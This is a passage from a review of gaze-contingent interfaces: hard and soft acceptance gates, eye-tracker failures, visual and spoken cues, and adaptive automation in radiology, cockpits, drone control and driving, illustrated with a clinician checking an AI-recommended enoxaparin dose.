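A hard gate blocks acceptance until the user has met the requirement, while a soft gate lets the user continue after a warning. Javed and Shehab's gate was hard. Lain and colleagues' gates were soft because users who gave a wrong answer could still visit the site after confirming that they wanted to.

In the retyping task, users gave wrong answers for 551 legitimate links and continued anyway for about 482 of them. They gave wrong answers for 339 phishing links and continued for about 154. Making that gate hard, by removing the option to continue, would have prevented up to 154 more visits to phishing sites but obstructed up to 482 visits to legitimate ones, although some users would have tried again and succeeded. Real inboxes usually contain a much smaller share of phishing emails than the three in 14 used here, so a hard gate would normally obstruct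 even more legitimate visits for each phishing visit it prevented.

At this point, users continued in 88% of cases when the link was legitimate and 45% when it was not. Many of them therefore used the warning to reconsider. A hard gate would have handled both kinds of link the same way.

A hard gate on AI advice makes most sense when the evidence is always relevant, always available and readable in a second or two, and when a mistake could do serious harm. In most hospitals, a kidney function result meets these conditions when a clinician is about to give enoxaparin. In an emergency, the result may not have arrived yet, so even a hard gate needs an override, such as approval by a second clinician.

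An override with a stated reason falls between the two. The clinician can accept without the required look, but has to say why, for example by choosing from a short list:

- **"I already know this value."** If clinicians often choose this and turn out to be right, the gate should count looks made earlier or on other screens.
- **"The tracker isn't detecting my eyes."** This points to a fault in the equipment, and repeated reports from one person suggest that they need a different kind of check.
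- **"This is urgent."** The designer can use these cases to decide when the gate should be off.

Choosing a reason to override the gate should take slightly longer than looking at the evidence, so that looking remains the easier option. A compulsory text box would take even longer, but people in a hurry may fill it with anything the software accepts. Javed and Shehab's gate had no override, so their results don't show how often people would use one, or whether having to give a reason would make them look instead.

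### What the gate does when the tracker loses the eyes

When eye tracking fails, a gaze-contingent prompt shows an unnecessary message, but a hard gate stops the user from working. In the cube puzzle study, a hard gate with no alternative would have locked out about one participant in eight, because the tracker couldn't follow their eyes.

Short gaps in eye tracking are the easiest to handle. People blink every few seconds, and each blink hides the pupil for a tenth of a second or more. If a gate requires 30 consecutive readings (three seconds) on the evidence and counts a missing reading as looking away, one blink restarts the count. The software can avoid this by ignoring gaps shorter than about half a second or by adding up separate looks.

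The chance of a missed look also grows with the number of areas the rule covers. If the rule covers three areas and the tracker registers 95% of genuine looks, with independent misses, it will register all three looks in 0.95³, or 86%, of fully inspected cases. In the other 14%, the button stays locked although the clinician has read everything. A second look will usually unlock it, unless the tracker is consistently wrong about one part of the screen.

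A consistent error in the reported gaze position is harder to detect than a missing signal, because the tracker still reports a position. The error can block acceptance while the user is reading the evidence, or allow it while the user is looking at something nearby. People usually look at a button as they click it, so the software can compare the reported gaze with the position of each click. If the two are regularly two centimetres apart, the software can prompt the user to recalibrate.

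If the tracker loses the eyes for longer, the designer has to decide whether the button stays locked. Keeping it locked blocks people because of their glasses, an eye condition or the way they sit. Unlocking it automatically removes the protection for those people and gives everyone else a reason to cover the camera. A better fallback is a check that doesn't depend on gaze, such as typing the kidney result. The software should switch to this check automatically as soon as too few readings are valid. People whom the tracker can never follow should be able to choose the typed check permanently, so they don't have to fail a calibration each time.

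## Highlighting missed evidence and issuing prompts

Highlights and prompts leave the accept button active, so designers can use them when the trigger is too unreliable for an acceptance gate. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cockpits, drone control and searches of X-ray images. In these experiments, the prompts usually pointed out something people had missed on the screen, and participants had no automated recommendation to accept or reject.

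### Choosing a highlight, a message, speech or a question

If the clinician in the dosing example is about to accept 80 mg of enoxaparin twice a day without having looked at the new kidney result, the interface could draw a coloured border around that result. A border directs the clinician to the source data and takes almost no time to understand, but it doesn't explain why the result matters. It suits experienced users and evidence that fits in a small area. A border around a four-page report wouldn't help much, because the reader would still have to find the relevant line.

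A short message, such as "New creatinine clearance at 9:20", shows what has changed, but users have to notice and read it, so its position matters. Jei and colleagues, who tested gaze-contingent cues in a simulated military command centre, put their messages just above a timeline that participants looked at often. One participant described reading that a drone had been destroyed, then looking at the map to see which one it was and whether the area was critical. A prompt to verify should likewise lead users to the source data. If the message also contains the value ("Creatinine clearance now 24"), the trigger should count a look at the message as a look at the result.

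Unlike a highlight, speech can reach people who are looking away from the screen. Jei and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of their visual cues and are testing the addition of sound. However, Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse (2018) point out in *Intelligent cockpit* that pilots absorbed in visual information can fail to hear an alarm, and they suggest using vibration at such moments. In earlier experiments that Jei and colleagues review, vibrating vests and belts improved performance, but people sometimes misunderstood where a vibration was directing them or what it meant. Another drawback of speech on a hospital ward is that patients and colleagues hear it too.

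A question works well when the user has to interpret the evidence. "Does this dose allow for the new kidney result?" makes the clinician connect two facts, whereas a border only draws attention to one. A question also works well when the trigger is unreliable, because the user can reply that they have already checked. It takes longer than the other cues, so it makes most sense just before the user accepts a recommendation, when an error could do serious harm.

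### Removing the cue after a look

The interface should remove a cue once the user has looked at the evidence for long enough to read it, and the designer has to decide whether the cue should come back. In ICUa (Integrated Cognitive User assistance), an experimental system for cockpit-style tasks, a highlight disappeared while the user was looking at the failing task and could return if they looked away without fixing the fault. In the dosing example, the cue doesn't need to return after one look at the kidney result unless the laboratory posts a new value.

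An interface can remove a cue at the right time only if the tracker registers the user's look. *Improving Pilot Situational Awareness Using a Gaze-Based Assisted Adaptive Interface* (Michanetzi, Fotopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a map that failed to remove its cues on time. The 34 participants, mostly students with no experience of flight simulators, flew a simulated aircraft while looking for red and blue symbols on a scrolling map. A white halo appeared around a symbol if it reached the middle of the screen before the tracker had recorded a look at it of at least 0.1 seconds. The halo was supposed to vanish as soon as the participant looked at the symbol.

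The map put halos around 680 of the 720 symbols, including 278 that participants had already seen. Every unseen symbol got a halo, which the researchers describe as perfect recall, but a map that put halos around all 720 symbols would have achieved the same recall. In the second half of the screen, participants saw 252 symbols, and the halo disappeared for only 33 of them. Michanetzi and colleagues propose better detection of fixations and a model of peripheral vision, since people may have noticed symbols without looking directly at them.

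The experiment therefore mostly compared halos on nearly everything with no halos at all. These are the numbers of symbols that participants saw, out of 720 in each condition:

| | Without halos | With halos |
|---|---|---|
| In the first half of the screen | 336 | 318 |
| In the second half | 205 | 252 |
| At any point | 440 | 449 |

The researchers emphasise the improvement in the second half, where the average number of symbols each participant saw rose from 5.69 to 7.00. But in 20 of the 47 additional sightings, the participant had already seen the symbol in the first half. Counting each symbol once, participants saw 61% without halos and 62% with them, so the halos barely reduced the number of symbols people missed altogether.

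### Visual cues for busy operators

Jei and colleagues' command centre study gives the best evidence that gaze-contingent cues can improve the outcome of a complex task. Twenty-five military students each led a simulated mission to protect a convoy, using three 70-inch displays and a touchscreen table. They supervised three drones searching for missiles, and had to stop or reroute the convoy before it came under fire. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map display. If a critical change, such as the loss of a drone, went unseen for three seconds, the interface showed a message, turned a status indicator red or made a red box blink.

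Each student did one run with the cues and one without, and half started with the cues. The score for a run combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late air strikes the student reported. Scores were better with the cues (p = 0.013), although most students later said they hadn't noticed them. But the improvement appeared only among students who did the run without cues first (p < 0.001). Those who started with the cues did about equally well in both runs (p = 0.770).

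Practice could explain this pattern. Suppose the cues add five points to a student's score, and practice from the first run adds another five to the second. Students who start without cues then score ten points more in their second run. Students who start with cues lose five points when the cues are removed and gain five from practice, so their scores stay the same. The cues would still have a real benefit of five points, averaged over both orders. But the cues might help only people who already know the task, or students who started with them might have learned what to watch for and kept doing so without them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

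The cues did not make decisions significantly faster. The researchers interrupted the mission with another task, then timed the students' first decision after it. When several actions were possible, students took a median of 7 seconds with cues and 11 without. When only one action was possible, they took 5 seconds with cues and 4 without.

The control run had no cues, so the benefit of tying the cues to gaze is unknown. A display that showed a message three seconds after every critical change, whether or not the student had seen it, might have worked just as well without an eye tracker.

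ICUa had no clear effect on performance. Its users had to keep a drifting target centred, maintain the levels in two tanks, and respond to changing lights and scales, all on one screen. When a task had been failing for two seconds, the software highlighted it and pointed to it with a small red arrow placed where the user was looking. It highlighted only one task at a time.

For the 13 people whose results allowed a comparison, failures in a difficult three-minute trial lasted an average total of 67 seconds with this guidance and 72 seconds without it (p = 0.56). Their gaze patterns didn't clearly change either. Highlights on two of the tasks stayed on for an average of three to four seconds, and some lasted more than 17 seconds, so people often ignored them despite the arrow.

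One possible reason is that the users already knew they were behind. In the difficult trials without guidance, at least one task was failing 67% of the time. A highlight can help users notice a problem they have overlooked, but it does little while they are busy fixing another one. The two-second delay also limited the guidance, because about half of all failures ended before a highlight could appear. A clinician about to accept a dose may be easier to redirect, since the evidence concerns the decision they are already making.

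When several things need attention at once, the interface can recommend which to deal with first. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) describes a control system for six drones that does this. When a drone entered a target area, the operator had to examine a photograph and respond before the drone left. If an operator usually needs three seconds and two drones will leave in two and four seconds, starting with the more urgent one could mean missing both. The software therefore used the operator's gaze, their usual speed and the state of each mission to recommend which drone to handle first.

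Thirty volunteers each handled 170 of these missions with a conventional system and 170 with the new one. They completed 97.3% of missions with the new system and 95.4% with the old one, and got 90.4% and 88.4% right, respectively. Each difference amounts to about three missions per person. But the new system also had three functions that didn't use gaze, such as changing a drone's panel colour as its time ran out, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gaze-based one. On a scale where zero meant no effect, volunteers rated the helpfulness of the gaze-based function at 0.40 on average, compared with 1.27 for the colour change.

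### Spoken alarms in the cockpit

The Flight Eye Tracking Assistant (FETA) uses speech to return a pilot's attention to neglected instruments. Its designers must decide how long a pilot can reasonably leave each instrument unwatched. To inform this decision, Lounis and colleagues recorded the gaze of 12 airline pilots during simulated landings. In some landings, the pilots also had to call out their distance from a radio beacon at short intervals, so the recordings included monitoring under a heavier workload.

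The designers can use such recordings to set a time limit for each instrument. If a pilot exceeds two limits at once, the alarms could conflict, so Lounis and colleagues planned to rank them by how often pilots normally look at each instrument. The reference can also differ between phases of flight, because an instrument that needs constant attention during landing may need only an occasional look during cruise.

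The version of FETA that pilots tested compared the current pilot's scan with a reference database from 16 airline pilots. It gave a spoken alarm if the difference became too great, for example because the pilot had gone too long without looking at the speed. Five airline pilots tried it during a simulated approach and landing. The alarms redirected their attention to critical instruments, but five pilots are too few to establish whether such alarms make flying safer.

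The trial also showed that the alarms need to take the state of the aircraft into account, to avoid unnecessary ones. A pilot can safely leave the speed unwatched for longer when it is steady and correct than when it is falling.

### Returning radiologists to places they have already looked at

The closest equivalent to sending a user back to the evidence comes from radiology, where several experiments gave people feedback based on their own gaze after they had searched an image. The earliest successes came from an unexpected finding. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) explains that radiologists had looked directly and at length at about 65% of the tumours they missed. Their gaze rested for an average of 2.44 seconds on areas with missed tumours and 2.76 seconds on tumours they reported, but only 0.51 seconds on areas they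 correctly judged to be free of tumours.

Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski used this difference in 1990. After a radiologist had searched a chest X-ray, their software circled every area where the radiologist's gaze had rested for more than a second, and the radiologist looked again. Any second look gives people another chance to find a tumour, so the researchers compared second looks with and without circles. With circles, true detections were 20% higher and false alarms were 27% lower.

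The improvement may have come more from the circles than from the gaze data. In a 1991 replication, the same researchers circled likely tumour sites without using gaze data, and overall detection improved by 21%, compared with 16% in the original experiment. Gaze data can still be useful when nobody knows where a tumour might be, but eye tracking may add little if detection software can choose the places to circle.

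The 1993 paper investigates why circles help. In one experiment, five trainee radiologists looked for very faint tumours in chest images. When they searched freely for 15 seconds, their AUC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing. When two lines on a blank screen showed them where to look before the image flashed for a fifth of a second, their AUC rose to 0.61. When the image also had a circle around that location, their AUC rose to 0.77. Knowing where to look therefore explained only part of the benefit. Krupinski and colleagues conclude that the circle also reduces interference from the surrounding anatomy.

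The circle also made people worse at detecting tumours outside it. A border around the kidney result could similarly distract the clinician from a dangerous drug listed beside it. If the clinician has missed both, the interface should highlight them together.

### Showing people what they haven't searched

Later researchers tried to prevent the other type of miss, in which people never look at the target. *RadAI* (2026) puts these search errors at roughly a third of misses in chest X-rays. Showing people which parts of an image they have skipped has rarely helped, even though they remember their own eye movements poorly.

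Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, ran six experiments in which a total of 109 people looked for a faint coloured shape, usually in an outdoor photograph. In the first three, people could hold down a key to tint either the areas they had looked at or those they hadn't. This made them neither faster nor more accurate. In the fourth, a grey mask covered each area until they looked there, which made searches much longer but didn't improve accuracy.

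In the last two experiments, people gave an answer, then saw the ten areas, out of 24, where they had looked least, and could change their answer. Accuracy improved in the fifth experiment but not in the sixth, which was identical except that targets were more common. Even in the fifth, the highlighted areas included the target in only about 8% of trials with a target, and people did no better in those trials. Drew and Williams therefore think the improvement was probably a false positive.

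*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) found that such feedback can do harm. In three of its four experiments, people looked for the character Waldo in crowded pictures, and he was present in 10% of trials. Their score, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, rose from 50% to 64% when a grey cover disappeared from each area as they looked at it. But when areas turned grey after people had looked at them, the score fell from 57% to 43%. People then returned to areas less often, although they might have examined only one of several figures there on their first look. In the third experiment, the picture cleared automatically in a fixed order without eye tracking, and the score fell from 49% to 32%. In the fourth, a simpler search for a T among Ls, neither kind of gaze feedback had an effect.

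A clinician who has seen the kidney result may need to return to it after reading the drug list. This is a reason not to grey out evidence or mark it as finished once the user has looked at it. The interface can instead remove the highlight and leave the result looking as it did before it was highlighted.

*The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* (Kok, Niehorster and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. It distinguishes search displays, which show where people have looked even briefly, from decision displays, which show where their gaze lingered. Search displays have mostly failed, while several experiments with decision displays have succeeded. An unsearched part of an image is usually empty, so sending someone there is seldom useful. A place where an expert's gaze lingered is more likely to contain something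 the expert considered but did not recognise.

That explanation fits the experiments, but it is not settled. The type of display wasn't the only difference between the studies, because the successful ones used radiology images, while those by Drew and Williams and by Peltier and Becker used other kinds of pictures. Kok and colleagues compared the two displays directly, with 78 medical students practising on 16 chest X-rays. Neither display improved performance in a later test without feedback, but that test measured learning, so it doesn't rule out a benefit while the display is available.

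The failures are less discouraging for gaze-contingent interfaces that deal with a few known facts. Drew and Williams didn't know which unsearched area held the target, as in a real search. In the dosing example, the designer knows that kidney function matters and where it appears, so the interface can highlight one relevant number instead of ten mostly empty areas.

A long look can mean uncertainty, as the success of decision displays suggests. If the clinician has looked at the kidney result for a long time and is about to accept a dose that conflicts with it, asking whether the dose fits the result would be more useful than highlighting the result again.

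### Second looks suggested by AI

AI can suggest where radiologists should look again without tracking their gaze. *Beyond the First Read* (2025) presents RADAR, which compares a radiologist's finished annotations with the X-ray and suggests regions that may contain missed abnormalities. On simulated errors, it found 78% of the missed abnormalities, but only 44% of its suggestions were correct, so the radiologist would have to dismiss more than half of them. Because RADAR runs after the reading, it doesn't influence the radiologist's first search.

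Marking suspected abnormalities from the start changes how people search. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected tumours. When a box correctly marked a tumour, they looked at the tumour 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer, but the whole reading took 4.9 seconds longer. A gaze-contingent version could wait until the radiologist has finished searching, then show only the boxes in areas they haven't examined. That might save time, but it wouldn't mark tumours the radiologist had looked at and failed to recognise.

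Awasthi, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis*, combine AI suggestions with gaze. Their system, CoRaX, receives the X-ray, the radiologist's report and a recording of the radiologist's eye movements. It works in three steps:

1. One model looks for abnormalities in the X-ray that the report doesn't mention.
2. A second model estimates when, during the reading, the radiologist's gaze was on each missing abnormality.
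3. The system uses the fixations from that period to mark a region, names the abnormality and asks the radiologist to consider it again.

The researchers tested CoRaX by altering reports for 271 X-rays to omit 93 abnormalities. The system identified 71 of these and made nine false suggestions. No radiologist received the suggestions during the test, and the researchers assumed that radiologists would accept every correct one and reject every false one.

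The simulated errors were also easier for CoRaX than real ones. The eye movements came from radiologists who had noticed and reported the abnormalities, and the researchers then removed those findings from the reports. A radiologist who really misses an abnormality may have looked at it differently or not at all. If they never looked at it, CoRaX has no fixations from which to locate the region.

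### Help based on rereading and lingering

An interface can also respond to signs that the user has looked at something without understanding it. *From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez et al., 2026) describes an AI assistant that uses gaze to identify which parts of a text a reader found difficult. The reader wears glasses that record their eye movements and the scene in front of them. Every half second, an AI model receives an image with a red dot at the point of gaze and logs which word or object the reader is looking at. A model then searches these logs for patterns such as rereading or lingering, and a voice assistant uses the results to offer help.

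In early trials, the assistant interrupted people while they were reading, often at bad moments, and frustrated them even when it was right about what they found difficult. The researchers therefore made it wait until the reader had finished the passage. They also instructed it to express uncertainty and ask whether the reader needed help before explaining anything.

In the main experiment, 36 people each read one passage with this assistant and another with an assistant that predicted the difficult parts from the text alone.

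| | Text-only assistant | Gaze-aware assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 88.9% | 96.3% |
| Definitions of terms | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| Understanding of concepts | 49.1% | 51.9% |
| Words the user spoke to the assistant | 83 | 57 |

The differences were statistically significant only for recall and the number of words spoken. The recall test asked for three facts per passage, so the improvement was about one extra fact for every four or five people. Danry and colleagues suggest that gaze helped the assistant choose what to explain but did not necessarily lead to deeper understanding. The experiment did not test whether people would detect errors in AI advice.

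For such advice, an equivalent time to offer help is when the user moves to accept the recommendation, because they have finished reading but can still change their mind. The assistant would need to be faster, though, because it took an average of 4.1 seconds to turn a look into available help, and the clinician in the dosing example accepted the recommendation after 3.5 seconds. A simple rule that checks whether the clinician has looked at the kidney result could respond almost immediately.

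The assistant also treated some careful reading as confusion. One participant complained that it offered help with passages they had reread, which were the ones they understood best. Another was comparing two terms to see how they were connected, and the assistant treated this as a need for a definition of each. People checking AI advice also reread and compare, for example by looking back and forth between a dose and a kidney result. If the interface treats that pattern as a sign of difficulty, it will interrupt the users who are checking most carefully.

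## Changing the level of automation when attention lapses

Highlights and prompts get users to look again without changing how work is divided between them and the system. Adaptive automation changes that division by handing work back to users who have stopped paying attention or taking work from users who have too much to do. The evidence comes mainly from simulated air traffic control and driving, where people supervise a continuous process instead of judging separate recommendations.

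### Handing work back or taking it over

In the dosing example, if the tracker shows that a clinician has accepted five doses in a row without looking at the patients' kidney results, the software could leave the next dose blank. The clinician would then have to look up the patient's weight and kidney result to calculate it.

That would help a clinician whose attention has drifted after a long run of correct recommendations. If the clinician is skipping checks because 12 orders are waiting and the phone keeps ringing, it would make things worse. The software should then take on more, for example by comparing each dose with the latest kidney result itself and putting the doubtful orders first. The gaze record is the same in both cases, so the designer needs other signals to choose between them:

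| Why the clinician isn't looking | Signs besides gaze position | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Attention has drifted | Few orders waiting, long idle periods | Hand back some calculations |
| Too much work | Many orders waiting, frequent interruptions | Take over or postpone routine work |
| Tiredness | Late in a shift, more and longer blinks | Suggest a break or call in a colleague |
| Already knows the result | Earlier look at the same value | None |

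A system can also use the person's performance as the trigger. Hinss and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators controlled an aerial drone and a ground vehicle together. When they became worse at detecting changes, the software automated part of their work, and their attention improved. But this trigger responds only after performance has fallen, and people who mostly watch automation do little that the system can measure. Researchers have tried eye and brain measurements because they are available continuously.

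### Separating disengagement from tiredness

*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eye movements can distinguish between disengagement and reduced vigilance as reasons for poor monitoring. Twelve volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Whenever it made a significant change to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, they had to judge whether the change followed a rule. They waited between 8 and 92 seconds for each change. The researchers assumed that longer waits would make people disengage from the task and that vigilance would decline over the session.

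After longer waits, people responded more slowly, and their eyes had made fewer jumps, with fewer but longer fixations. The effect on eye movements was small, with roughly 10% fewer jumps after the longest wait than after the shortest. As the session went on, people blinked more often and for longer, and their fixations became shorter. Longer fixations therefore suggested disengagement, while shorter fixations with more blinking suggested tiredness.

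These averages are not yet very useful for deciding what to do about one person. The best model for predicting from eye measurements whether a response would be slow or fast was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Responses also didn't slow over the session, so it is unclear how much vigilance declined. The experiment had no condition in which people were overloaded. The number of waiting orders is probably a better signal of overload than any eye measurement, and using it avoids the legal risk of inferring a worker's mental state.

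### Returning work to air traffic controllers

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) tested whether handing work back to supervisors keeps them alert. Fourteen professional Italian air traffic controllers each completed two 45-minute simulations based on traffic at Munich airport. In one, automation stayed at a high level, resolving conflicts between aircraft by itself while the controller watched. In the other, it switched between that level and a low one.

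At the low level, controllers had to take charge of each arriving aircraft and resolve conflicts by hand. They also supervised a larger area and answered questions about the traffic. The interface used eye tracking only at this level, to highlight any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles since the controller last looked at it. That takes 30 seconds at 180 knots and 20 seconds at 270 knots, so controllers needed to look at faster aircraft more often.

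Brain activity, not gaze, determined when the level of automation changed. Scalp electrodes recorded each controller's electroencephalogram (EEG) during a 15-minute calibration. The software learned to distinguish the first five minutes, when the researchers asked two questions to keep the controller alert, from the last five, when they assumed alertness had fallen. It then calculated a vigilance score, normally between 0 (low) and 1 (high). Every five minutes, it lowered the level if vigilance had been mostly low and raised it if vigilance had been mostly high.

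| | Constant high automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Time classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in score from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The differences in average score, time at low vigilance and fixations were statistically significant, but the researchers didn't test the fall in score. Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner with adaptive automation (p = 0.045). Their own ratings of workload and mind wandering did not differ significantly.

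The vigilance score is weak evidence of a benefit because it also controlled the level of automation. Low automation gave controllers more to do, which could have changed their brain activity whether or not they were monitoring the traffic better. The fixation rate is also ambiguous, because Di Flumeri and colleagues interpret fewer fixations as a sign of more careful processing, whereas Ficarella and colleagues found fewer fixations when people had disengaged.

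The abstract lists performance among the measures that confirmed the benefit, but the researchers later explain that they couldn't measure performance because full automation left the controllers nothing to do. The experiment also didn't test changing the level at random times. The researchers expect random changes to work less well, but a fixed schedule of ten minutes of manual work every half hour might be just as effective without electrodes. The results suggest that active work keeps supervisors engaged. They don't establish that measuring brain activity improves the timing, or that controllers would catch more of the automation's mistakes.

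### Taking over from distracted drivers, or handing back to them

In *Adaptive automation* (2018), Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter tested using gaze to trigger both increases and decreases in automation. Thirty-one people steered a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h along an empty road. Each drive lasted almost six minutes, and six times during it a beep told them to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel. They had to look at the player while changing the CD.

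Each person drove under three conditions. In the manual condition, they always steered. In the backup condition, they steered until they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds, and automation then steered until they had looked back for a total of 4.5 seconds. In the forced condition, automation steered until the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and the driver then had to steer until they had looked at the screen for 4.5 seconds.

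| Median result | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Average distance while the driver was steering | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| **Number of people who preferred it** | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The lane was five metres wide, so an error of 2.5 metres put the middle of the car on the lane marking. The forced condition had the smallest average error only because automation was steering 76% of the time. When drivers had to take over, they steered worse than in either of the other conditions. Their largest errors were clearly greater than in the backup condition, but the difference from manual driving was not significant at the study's strict threshold of 0.005 (p = 0.044).

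With backup automation, people also looked away from the road more and scored higher on the CD task, apparently because they trusted the automation to steer. That was safe in this simulation, where the automation always worked and there was no other traffic. On a real road, the same habit could leave drivers unprepared if the automation failed.

Forcing people to steer did not bring their eyes back to the road. They looked away slightly more than in manual driving, although the condition was designed to make them look away less. But because everyone was instructed to look at the CDs and scored on the task, the experiment can't show whether the prospect of losing automation would stop drivers from choosing to pick up a phone.

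### Driver monitoring in production cars

Driver monitoring is probably the most widespread use of gaze-triggered prompts. A camera tracks the driver's head and eyes, and the car warns the driver when they look away for too long. According to Captain Compliance's *ADDW Systems Explained*, the EU has required distraction warnings in new vehicle types since July 2024 and in every newly registered vehicle since July 2026.

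The argument for these warnings is that long glances away from the road are dangerous. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Automation makes such glances more tempting. In a review cited by Cabrall and colleagues, people in highly automated cars completed 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car display as people driving manually.

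The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) set the legal minimum for distraction warnings in cars. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds, for example at their lap or a low central screen. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. Manufacturers can add 1.5 seconds in conditions that make the eyes harder to track. The warning must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and it can intensify until the driver looks up. Looking through the windows doesn't normally count as distraction. Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

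Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, goes further. Its tests are voluntary, but manufacturers want the points. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) covers driving in general, and Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) covers cars that control both speed and steering under the driver's supervision. A car that earned points for every stage would respond like this:

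1. The driver looks away. Within one second, the car makes its collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive, so that it acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver.
2. The car gives a reminder, by sight and by sound or vibration, after a single look away of three to four seconds. It also does so when shorter looks add up to ten seconds within half a minute. During assisted driving, the limit for a single look can be half as long again in undemanding conditions.
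3. If the driver's eyes don't return to the road within three seconds of the reminder, the car can classify the driver as unresponsive and give a further warning.
4. No more than five seconds after that warning begins, the car takes control. It keeps steering while it slows to a stop or a crawl, and it earns extra points for moving to a slower lane or the hard shoulder.
5. If a driver who does respond is distracted three times within 30 minutes, the car makes assisted driving unavailable for the rest of the journey.

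At the longest of these times, the car would take control about 14 seconds after the driver first looked away, or 12 seconds without the extra allowance for assisted driving. In the final two stages, the car does more if the driver is unresponsive, because they can't take over, and less if the driver keeps looking away, because they are still able to drive. The lockout is optional but earns bonus points.

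Euro NCAP also limits the credit a car receives for capable automation. If a car scores 90 for assistance but only 60 for keeping the driver engaged, Euro NCAP counts the lower score. Assisted driving must switch off within ten seconds if the monitoring system stops working.

Gaze will probably matter more as drivers take their hands off the wheel. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that a UN working party has backed rules that permit hands-off assisted driving on motorways and allow the car to start manoeuvres such as overtaking by itself. According to session records published by GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the improved driver monitoring but warned that these extensions might make assisted driving too similar to full automation.

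None of these rules is evidence that reminders make drivers more attentive. Euro NCAP awards points based on laboratory checks of whether a car detects distraction and responds in time. The checks don't measure whether drivers then look away less or crash less. Drivers may also adapt to the reminders. Even a reminder that brings a driver's eyes back to the road may not prevent a crash, because drivers sometimes hit things they were looking at.

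### From watching a road to checking a recommendation

Driver monitoring systems mostly have to detect whether the driver's eyes are on the road. A clinician, however, has to check a recommendation against source data. A system that detected only whether the clinician's eyes were on the screen would count them as attentive even if they read only the recommended dose and accepted it.

The time limits used in driver monitoring don't carry over to automated recommendations either, because they reflect how far a car travels while nobody is watching, which at 130 km/h is 126 metres in 3.5 seconds. A dose recommendation becomes dangerous when the clinician accepts it, however long they looked away beforehand. Driver monitoring is therefore a closer model for preventing omission errors during continuous supervision, such as watching several drones, than for preventing commission errors.

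Gradual escalation is more useful. If a clinician accepts a recommended dose without checking the kidney result, a dosing interface could highlight that result. It could require the clinician to type the value after a second unchecked acceptance, and leave the dose blank after a third. Only clinicians who don't respond to one step have to do the extra work of the next.

A full lockout would be riskier because a careless clinician's patients would lose the protection of the safety alerts. Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions in the experiment described earlier. The software could instead withhold the suggested dose but keep its safety alerts on.

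### Abrupt handovers

The forced condition in the driving experiment shows how a handover can go wrong. While automation was steering, the physical steering wheel was disconnected from the simulated one. When the driver regained control, the simulated wheel jumped to the physical wheel's position. Cabrall and colleagues think this may explain the large errors. The only warning was a dashboard bar that turned yellow 0.75 seconds before the handover, which drivers would probably miss because they were looking at the CD player.

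When a car hands control back because the driver's attention has lapsed, the warning has to reach someone who is looking elsewhere. Euro NCAP awards points for a sound or vibration when a car reduces its assistance. A car could also keep steering until the driver has looked back and taken hold of the wheel. Software that recommends drug doses can leave an order unsigned until the clinician returns to it.

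Users also need to know which tasks are theirs. If the software stops comparing doses with kidney results and the clinician thinks it still does, nobody checks the dose. Researchers call this mode confusion. A small icon is a poor way to signal the change to people who have already stopped looking carefully at the screen. Leaving the dose field blank is clearer, because the clinician can't continue without noticing that the work has changed.

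Even a well-announced change can make people perform worse. Hinss and colleagues review experiments in which people became slower and less accurate when they switched tasks, and fatigue worsened this in most of the experiments that examined it. Handing work to a tired person could therefore cause the errors it is meant to prevent. Advance notice seems to help. In one experiment, people made almost 30% fewer errors when a cue showed which task came next, although the researchers did not report whether this was statistically significant.

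### Switching back and forth

An interface with a single threshold can change the level of automation repeatedly even when the user's state has hardly changed. Suppose it hands work back to the user whenever a vigilance score falls below 0.50 and automates the work again when the score rises above 0.50. If the score over five minutes is 0.52, 0.48, 0.51, 0.47 and 0.53, the level of automation would change four times.

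Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a state prevent this. If the interface hands work back when the score falls below 0.40 and takes it over again when the score rises above 0.60, the same five scores cause no change. Cabrall and colleagues similarly used different times, 1.5 seconds to start a change and 4.5 seconds to reverse it. In the backup condition, a short glance back at the CD player did not restart the 4.5-second count, so the automation could return control to a driver who was still finishing the task. In the forced condition, looking away for a third of a second restarted the count.

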